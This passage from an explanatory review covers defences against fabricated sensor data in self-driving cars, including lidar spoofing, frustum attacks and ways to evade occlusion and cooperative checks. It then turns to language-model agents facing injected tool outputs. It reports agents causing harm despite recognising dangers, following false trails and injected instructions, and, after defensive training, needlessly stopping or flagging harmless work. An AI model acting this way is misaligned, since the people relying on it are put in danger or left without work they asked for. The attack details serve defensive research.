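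CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. With 200 false points, the most the researchers' equipment could inject, the success rate stayed below 9.5%.

The team also built the same cue into a detector design called sequential view fusion (SVF). A first network processes the scan from the lidar's own viewpoint, where a hidden car appears right beside whatever hides it, and scores how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle. The detector then receives the points with their scores. This reduced average attack success to 2.3%. Two older designs also included the lidar's viewpoint but were as vulnerable to the attack as the original detector, because they relied mainly on the other views.

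For comparison, Sun and colleagues trained two ordinary detectors on scenes with two fakes added to each, drawn from a set of 100. Attack success fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% on the other. Both also became more than 10% worse at detecting the most difficult real cars, which include heavily hidden ones. The researchers think the small gain came from the detectors becoming worse at recognising partly hidden cars, real or fake, much as agent B in the earlier example stopped less often for everything.

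This adversarial training was mild. It used a fixed set of fakes instead of the ones that best fool the network at each stage of training, so a stronger version might have done better. SVF is also a trained network, but it learned from ordinary road data without any fakes. Its advantage came from a design that pushed it to use the physical cue.

### What the checks cost on real cars

Average precision is a standard score for detectors that rewards finding real objects without reporting false ones. On moderately difficult cars with no attack, the scores were:

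| Detector | Unchanged | With CARLO | With SVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 76.9% | 78.6% | 74.1% |
| PointRCNN | 78.6% | 78.6% | 76.6% |

CARLO slightly improved one detector by removing some of its ordinary mistakes, such as reporting a flower bed as a car. SVF lowered both detectors' performance by 2 to 3 percentage points.

At least 99.5% of the objects that CARLO rejected in the attack tests were fake. The rest were real cars, all at least 40 metres away. But every scene in these tests contained a fake. In 10,000 such scenes, CARLO would reject about 9,500 fakes and up to 48 real cars. If only one scene in 10,000 contained a fake, it would reject at most one fake and still up to 48 real cars. Sun and colleagues argue that cars so far away do not affect immediate driving decisions, which is reasonable in a city, but at 120 km/h a car covers 40 metres in 1.2 seconds.

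### Fakes behind real cars

A camera offers another check, because a laser aimed at the lidar adds nothing to the camera image. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested four detectors that combine the two sensors. Fakes placed in open space generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of them. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

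The researchers then found a "frustum attack", which adds false lidar points that are consistent with the camera image. A single image shows an object's direction but not its distance, so a car in the image could be anywhere in a pyramid-shaped region, or frustum, that widens away from the camera. The attacker chooses a real car and places false points in that region, in front of the car or behind it along the victim's line of sight.

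They simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven detectors, varying the number of points and their distance from the real car. For nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away, some combination produced a false vehicle, usually with fewer than 20 points. At 35 metres, some combination also made about half of the real cars disappear from all but one detector. A car counted as vulnerable if any combination worked, so an attacker who had to guess the right one would succeed less often.

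The team also ran successful frustum attacks against three defences. One of them, ShadowCatcher, examines the "shadow" behind an object, where the lidar should receive no returns.

| Defence | Fakes that still succeeded | Real objects rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO, seven detectors | 92.3–100% | Not reported |
| SVF, one detector | 90.3% | Not reported |
| ShadowCatcher, four camera-lidar detectors | 57.8–90.5% | 64.4–96.9% |

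With each of those four detectors, ShadowCatcher accepted fakes more often than real objects, so its d′ was negative. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt the defences because no code was available, and their ShadowCatcher used a detector's imperfect output instead of the true object positions used in the original. The result may understate how well the original design works, but a car on the road has only the imperfect output to use.

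All the fakes in this test were 5 to 16 metres behind a real car. The real car stops the laser pulses, so the space behind it counts as hidden, just as the space around a real second vehicle would. The test does not show that CARLO would miss a fake in front of a real car, where a fake is most likely to cause a false stop. In a separate simulation without CARLO, such a fake made Apollo brake hard.

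A fake object placed behind a real car avoids the occlusion check but can still be dangerous. Some detectors allow only one object for each box in the camera image, so they report the fake and drop the real car. The planning software then receives a distance to the car ahead that is too large. The attacker gives up a likely false stop but may cause the vehicle to miss a real hazard.

Attackers can also make CARLO reject a real car as fake by adding false points behind it, which look like pulses that passed through the car. With up to 200 randomly placed points, this worked on about 40% of cars 50 metres away. CARLO also gave almost no protection against simple fakes 30 metres away in open space, because fewer pulses cross a distant object and the ratios become less informative.

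The physical evidence for the frustum attack is limited. The researchers used a laser to make a lidar register false points at chosen distances behind a real car, but both the laser and the lidar were stationary. They did not show that an attacker could keep the laser aimed at a moving lidar.

### Objects do not jump

A real object's position must also fit where it was a moment ago. Self-driving systems commonly check this with a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's next position and accepts a new reading if

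zᵀ Q⁻¹ z ≤ τ

Here z is the gap between the prediction and the reading, Q describes how large such gaps normally are, and τ is the largest result the system accepts. A fake that appears for one frame or jumps across the road will usually fail this check.

A fake that changes gradually can pass a physical consistency check. In one simulation by Hallyburton and colleagues, the attacker placed ten false readings over two seconds so that a vehicle seemed to accelerate towards the victim. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision about a second later. In another, five false readings in one second made the car ahead appear to pull away, which would lead adaptive cruise control to speed up towards it. The tracker already had an accurate record of that car's movement, but each false reading was close enough to the last to be accepted.

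Continuity can also be used to correct a false position before the policy acts on it. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust motion planning for mobile robots under attacks against obstacle localization*, do this with a network called a generator. It receives an obstacle's previous position and velocity and its newly reported position, which may be false, and estimates the true position. A learned planner then chooses the robot's movement from the estimate. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the estimates from real positions, while the generator minimises

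E [ log(1 − D(z̃)) ] + average of ‖z − z̃‖

Here z is a real record of an obstacle's previous position, velocity and current position, and z̃ is the same record with the generator's estimate in place of the current position. D(z̃) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that z̃ is real. The first term rewards plausible positions and the second rewards accurate ones.

The defense raised the robot's success rate from 68.3% to 95.5% when the attacker added random errors to obstacle positions, and from 52.2% to 96.3% when the attacker replaced the positions with random values. With conventional filters, the rate was about 64.5% in both cases.

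The set-up suggests that the generator can do well by ignoring the random position, which carries no information, and extrapolating from the previous position and velocity, though the paper does not test this. This works only if the velocity is accurate, and the planner also receives the velocities uncorrected. A position that drifted slowly would be harder to reject than one that jumped at random. The method corrects an obstacle's position but does not check whether the obstacle exists, so an invented obstacle would remain in the planner's input.

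### Views from other vehicles

In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) compare lidar scans from neighbouring cars, which view the same place from different angles. A narrow laser beam aimed at one car adds false points only to that car's scan, so they will be missing from the scan of a neighbour with a clear view of the same spot. The comparison can also reveal a real obstacle that the attacker has hidden from one car, and the controller then steers around it. In simulation, the method correctly identified each kind of attack, but the researchers assume that only one attack occurs at a time and that a spoofing laser reaches only one lidar.

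In their 2023 study of fabricated data, Zhang and colleagues proposed Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), a defence for cases where the attacker is a neighbouring car. Each car shares a map that marks every area of the road as free, occupied or unknown. CAD treats a detected vehicle as suspicious if another car has marked that space free, and an occupied area as suspicious if the combined data contain no vehicle there.

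CAD flagged 81% to 84% of the simulated attack scenarios, below the paper's headline figure of 91.5% with a 3% false-positive rate, possibly because some attempted attacks failed and left nothing to flag. CARLO did much worse when the attacker calculated where real laser pulses would have hit the fake car and let none pass through it. Its classifications were then close to random, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

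CAD needs at least one uncompromised car that can see the place in question. In the simulated traffic, such cars covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. CAD also works less well for small objects. In tests with fake pedestrians, its false-positive rate rose to 14.5%.

Ordinary errors in timing and position make the maps disagree slightly, so CAD ignores disagreements smaller than about 2.7 square metres. The gradual shifts in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* stay within that tolerance. A car shifted by half a metre still overlaps most of its true position, and CAD caught only 4.6% of shifts smaller than half a metre.

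The paper's own defence, PoseGuard, examines only vehicles that could affect the victim's driving, and compares the data each car has sent about them. At a 5% false-positive rate, it detected 58% to 84% of gradual attacks in simulated data and about half in data from real roads. But it mostly detects how the attacker made the fake, by amplifying its data to outweigh the other cars'. In single-frame tests without amplification, PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of attacks. The unamplified attacks still moved the vehicle roughly where the attacker wanted 42% to 68% of the time, compared with 75% to 94% for the full attack. An attacker who accepts a lower success rate can therefore amplify less and be harder to detect.

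### When any vehicle may send false data

Most of these comparisons treat the victim's own data as reliable. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and uses the previous frame as the reference. In its data, the objects detected in consecutive frames had a similarity of about 0.8 without an attack and rarely more than 0.3 with one.

In each frame, the method divides the cars into two groups, combines the data within each group, and compares the result with the last reliable frame. If k cars are malicious, a randomly chosen group contains none of them with a probability of about 1/2ᵏ. The share of successful checks, η, therefore gives an estimate of the number of malicious cars:

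k ≈ log₂(1/η)

If a quarter of the checks succeed, there are probably two. The method uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each car is trustworthy, and excludes any car that has never been in a group that passed.

With five cars, two of them malicious, one attack cut a detector's average precision from 80.7% to 17.0%. The defence restored it to 68.9%, better than the 56.4% that a car achieved alone. It found every malicious car, usually within five frames, but when two of the five were malicious it also wrongly excluded 6% of the trustworthy ones. Larger groups took much longer, about 100 frames for 15 cars and up to 500 for 20, which is 50 seconds at ten frames a second.

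The method assumes that the first frame is correct. The attacks in the tests also changed the detected objects abruptly. A vehicle that moves by less than half a metre per frame would probably still match its previous position, so the gradual attack that evades CAD might evade this defence too. Yu and colleagues do not report testing the defence against that attack.

### Stripes that move a real obstacle

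Attackers can also leave a real object in place and falsify only its distance. A stereo camera calculates distance from two images taken side by side:

distance = F × B / d

F is the focal length, B is the space between the two cameras, and d is how far the object shifts from one image to the other. To find d, the software looks for matching patches in the two images. On a striped surface, a patch may match several stripes almost equally well, and choosing the wrong one gives the wrong distance.

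*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) shows that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns. With one commercial camera, the researchers made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real-world driving test, half a second of attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving system. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h. The researchers found the same weakness in conventional matching software and in neural networks.

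In the driving test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error as the projected pattern, without an attacker.

An occlusion check would detect little wrong here, because the vehicle is real and blocks the view behind it. A neighbouring car with an accurate lidar could still detect that the distance was wrong. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that the leading existing defences failed, and they propose a check based on similarity scores, which measure how well parts of the two images match. In conventional software, the check detects repeated patterns and keeps the system from choosing the wrong match. For neural networks, they changed the models themselves, which they say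 was meant to remove the cause of the error instead of training on more examples of difficult patterns. They tested the defence in simulation and on a real vehicle, but other researchers have had little time to attack it.

### Does physics generalise better than examples?

There is some evidence that physical consistency checks work better than training alone. CARLO's developers set its thresholds using fakes that imitated hidden and distant cars, but it also cut the success rate of an older, optimised attack by Cao and colleagues from more than 95% to below 5% on a newer version of Apollo. By contrast, the robots hardened against one kind of camera patch had almost no protection against another.

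A physical rule also lets an engineer work out in advance what an attacker needs. To pass an occlusion check in an open lane, the attacker has to account for nearly every pulse that a real car would have stopped. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would take about 1,500 false points, and that no detector could then distinguish the fake from a real car, so the car should brake. Later lasers can inject more points than that. To pass a comparison with neighbouring cars, an attacker has to deceive every car with a view of the place. Adversarial training doesn't let an engineer work out such requirements, because nobody knows exactly which features the network has learned to use.

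The checks share two weaknesses with training. A check covers only the inconsistencies its designer thought of, much as training covers only the attacks a developer included. A check must also tolerate ordinary errors, and an attacker can stay within that tolerance. CAD's tolerance of 2.7 square metres leaves room for a shifted car, just as a small attack budget in training leaves an agent unprepared for stronger changes. Checks also cannot detect a perfect illusory attack, because it leaves no inconsistency.

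How much a check helps also depends on what the car does when an obstacle fails it. CARLO's detection figures imply that a fake is about 200 times as likely to fail as a real car if each test scene contained one real car, or about 1,000 times if each contained five. In the earlier example with a loss ratio of 1,000, driving on required a ratio of 9,000, so a failed check would not justify ignoring the obstacle. A failed check is stronger evidence of a fake when the obstacle is nearby, because all of CARLO's errors involved distant cars. It would lose that strength if an attacker made real cars fail the check too.

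## Do agents built on language models tell real obstacles from fabricated ones?

Agents built on language models only partly distinguish real obstacles from fabricated ones. They often follow fabricated leads into dead ends, and those that control robots often carry on despite dangers they identify when asked. Adversarial training can make agents ignore nearly all injected instructions, but tests so far do not show whether hardened agents still heed real warnings.

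A language-model agent calls tools, such as a search engine or an email program, and the text they return is its observation. An obstacle can be an error message, a warning that an action is unsafe, or a trail of links that leads nowhere, and an attacker who controls a tool or a web page can fabricate any of these. If the agent controls a robot, an obstacle can also be a danger in a camera image, such as a cat in the path of a closing door. Most of the research uses agents without adversarial training, so it doesn't show how hardening changes the way agents handle obstacles.

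### False facts and false trails

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. They tested five unhardened agents against two kinds of attack in more than 11,000 runs.

One kind of attack adds false content to the ten search results from which the agent judges whether a claim is true. The attacker has written one, three or five of those results. The other kind adds false structure to a collection of 9,878 real papers, which the agent explores by following citations to review the research on a topic. Here the attacker has added invented papers that cite one another in a circle. The agent can make only ten tool calls, so it can waste many of them on the invented papers even if it believes nothing false.

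Without an attack, 7.9% of the agents' verdicts on claims were wrong. One false search result in ten raised this to 40.2%, and five raised it to 57.9%. The results for each agent were:

| Agent | Wrong verdicts with five false results | Runs that entered the false trail | Entered it, among runs that followed citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% | 99.0% |
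| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% | 87.5% |

Llama-3 usually avoided the false trails because it hardly used its tools. It opened a paper and followed its citations in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trail in 7 of those 8. The random policy in the three-state example similarly escaped by ignoring its observations.

In a smaller test of five newer models, wrong verdicts fell to 42.5% on average, but 72.7% of runs still entered the false trail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the fewest wrong verdicts, 26.3%, but still entered the trail 58% of the time. A model that resists false content can therefore still follow false structure. Some newer models left the trail sooner than others. Invented papers made up less than 20% of the papers visited by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but more than half for two of the other models.

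Zhan and colleagues' figures do not support their further claim that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. Of the original five models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the fewest wrong verdicts and, leaving aside Llama-3, entered the trail least often. Among the newer models, the two with the fewest wrong verdicts were also the two that entered it least often. The researchers' statistical evidence is that features that predict when one attack succeeds are almost useless for predicting when the other does. This suggests that the attacks exploit different weaknesses, but not that fixing one makes the other worse.

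The agents could recognise some fakes. Invented papers misled them in 26.4% of runs when the papers had obvious anomalies, such as made-up journals, and in 55.4% when the papers were convincing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes noticed that a famous paper was missing from the search results and relied on what it already knew. The attacker could not alter that knowledge, and the agents had no other independent way to check.

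An attacker can also make true information look doubtful, which resembles a removal attack. The agents misjudged 14.5% of true claims when they were worded cautiously ("results suggest") and 6.8% when the same claims were worded confidently. This is weak evidence because the percentages work out to only about ten errors versus five.

Two simple defences made the agents more suspicious without training them. One filtered out text to which a language model assigned a low probability, and the other instructed the agent to scrutinise what its tools returned. Both reduced the success rate of false trails from 48.5% to zero and that of false content from 41% to between 14% and 22%. But the agents also rejected genuine results, so they completed only about half of their tasks when there was no attack, down from 83%.

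### Recognising a danger but not acting on it

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested how agents respond to real hazards, though only in simulation. Twelve unhardened agents controlled a robot arm at a kitchen table. Following a household instruction would cause harm in 91 scenes and was safe in 12 similar ones. In one hazardous scene, the agent was told to close a microwave with a cat in the path of the door. The hazardous tasks had no safe solution, so the correct response was to refuse.

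The researchers also asked each agent whether carrying out the instruction would be risky, without letting it control the robot. Five of the twelve show the range of results:

| Agent | Hazardous instructions judged risky | Refused for safety | Caused harm | Safe scenes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
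| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

Qwen3-VL caused the least harm, but mainly because it could rarely complete any task, even a safe one. Across all twelve agents, 37.4% of hazardous runs ended in harm and 27.3% in a safe refusal. In the rest, the agent failed for some other reason.

Agents caused harm most often when only the image revealed the danger. Poisoning was the worst category, with harm in 61.1% of runs. Its tasks included putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach, which looks much less dangerous than dropping a knife. In 48.7% of the harmful runs, the agent's written comments never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The driving model similarly failed to act on available information when it detected a stopped car but did not brake in time.

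### Treating a real danger as fake

An agent can also dismiss a real hazard as fake. When Chang and colleagues did not tell the agents that the scene was real, the agents often called the baby a doll and carried on. The researchers therefore added this sentence for the main experiment: "This is a real home and everything in the images is real."

That sentence alone made little difference. Harm was 39.5% without it and 37.4% with it. The agents given the sentence also wrote a short comment after acting. A stronger reminder added that people, babies and animals were living beings, not dolls, toys or models. It reduced harm to 30.4% and raised safe refusals from 27.3% to 36.6%.

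These results are hard to interpret because the baby in a simulator is not real. An agent that calls it a doll may have correctly recognised the simulation, and might be careful in a real home. Or it may tend to mistake babies for dolls, which would be dangerous there. Both agents would behave the same way in this test. A test with a physical robot would not distinguish them either if the researchers used a doll in place of a baby, as they would presumably have to.

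The reminder both states that the victims are real and prompts the agent to look for them. The reminder's first sentence had only a small effect, which suggests that the prompt to look matters more. The agents' comments in the main experiment also suggest this, since they misdescribed the victim or the hazard in only 8.7% of harmful runs, though this rose to 21% when the victim was a baby.

### Warning about everything

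Chang and colleagues asked about risk only in the hazardous scenes, so a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%. The gap between what the agents recognise and what they do may therefore be smaller than it looks.

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also included safe scenes. It introduced a "guardrail", a separate model that judges from a photograph whether a proposed action is risky. The test has 179 risky cases and 150 benign ones, built around changes to the action or the scene. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip is benign, and so is watering the plant when there is no power strip below it. A model therefore cannot pass by reacting to the power strip alone.

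Always answering "risky" would be correct in 54.4% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4%, GPT-5.1 55.8% and the larger version of EMBGuard 54.3%. Four people who judged a sample of 40 photographs scored 85.6%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro called 83.3% of the benign cases risky. Its overall score implies that it also flagged about 93% of the risky ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.5. The human score would correspond to a d′ of about 2.1 if people made both kinds of error equally often.

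The models did somewhat better at checking the steps of household tasks in a simulator. The last column follows from the published rates, as does the share of risky steps that EMBGuard flagged:

| Model | Risky steps flagged | Safe steps flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 71% | 34% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64% | 29% | 0.9 |
| EMBGuard, larger version | 71% | 39% | 0.9 |

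The four models tell risky steps from safe ones about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they warn. Choi and colleagues present EMBGuard's lower rate of false alarms as an advantage over Gemini, but a higher warning threshold would reduce Gemini's false alarms too. EMBGuard's real advantage is that it separates risky from safe steps about as well as much larger models with only 4 billion parameters, taking about 0.7 seconds per judgement on a single graphics processor.

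EMBGuard was trained on 15,100 pairs of images and actions, about half of them benign, but not against an attacker. The test also included no fabricated hazards, so it measures whether a model can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, not whether it can tell real hazards from fabricated ones.

### Training against injected text

The most direct evidence about hardening comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*. They trained agents to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or other data that the agent reads. A second language model first learns to write injected text that works on the agent. It earns extra reward when a successful attack uses a new strategy instead of rewording an old one. The agent then trains on these attacks with the reward

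r = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. An agent that stops whenever something looks suspicious earns nothing. Another part of the training favours words that the agent would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injected text than if told to obey it.

The emphasis on variety came from a comparison of two older attack generators. The first beat a small agent on 69% of the training tasks and the second on 33%. But the agent was more vulnerable to new attacks after training on the first generator's attacks. The strongest of three new attacks then succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after training on the second generator's. He and colleagues suspect that the generators had applied a few strategies to many tasks. When they used the same training method with their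 own, more varied attacks, the strongest new attack succeeded 20% of the time.

They then tested the complete method on tasks and attacks left out of training. Some attacks used fixed text. Others were adaptive, with a program that rewrote the text up to about 250 times per task in response to what the hardened agent did. The table shows results before and after hardening:

| Model | Success of fixed attacks | Success of strongest adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
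|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% → 0.4% | 17.5% → 2.5% | 40.2% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7% → 0.5% | 70.0% → 5.0% | 93.8% → 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% → 2.2% | 92.5% → 10.0% | 50.5% → 49.5% |

Hardening with the complete method had a negligible effect on ordinary tasks, changing each model's result by one task in 97. Simpler training was much more harmful. After the researchers trained Llama to copy correct actions despite attacks from the older generators, it completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks. Under the adaptive attacks, even the complete method reduced the share of users' tasks that Qwen3.6 completed, from 97.5% to about 89%.

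This result is better than most of those against adaptive attackers in games and driving, but the attackers were fairly weak. They used a small language model (4 billion parameters), had no instructions tailored to the defence, and attacked only 40 tasks, so a 10% success rate means four successes. He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger effort might succeed more often. They also ran only one round of attack and training, so they could not detect weaknesses that hardening itself creates.

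### Why injected instructions are an easier problem

An agent can resist injected instructions without judging whether the text is true. The hardened agents learn to check whether the latest data contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's goal. They can ignore any new goal that appears in a web page, because data from a web page has no authority to set one.

A rule about which sources may give orders can't separate real warnings from fabricated ones, because both can arrive through the same tool. Suppose a payment tool reports that an invoice has already been paid. The agent should stop if the report is true and continue if an attacker made it up. To find out, it has to check the payment record or another source that the attacker does not control.

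Training against injected text can also make an agent distrust useful information. *RAISED* (2026) describes an agent that had to change a password without further help from the user. The ordinary model found the verification code with its tools and changed the password. After defensive training, the model stopped and asked the user for the code. The paper attributes such failures to training that discourages following directions in tool outputs but does little to encourage acting on legitimate ones. Its examples cover several models and defences but do not show how common the problem is.

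Separate detectors of injected text can also flag harmless text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that one detector flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs on a standard benchmark, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector flagged none of those outputs, so false alarms on this scale are avoidable.

He and colleagues do not report how often their hardened agents heed genuine warnings. The agents probably do not distrust tools in general, because they scored well on ordinary tasks that required information from those tools. But they could still ignore the rare message that should make them stop.
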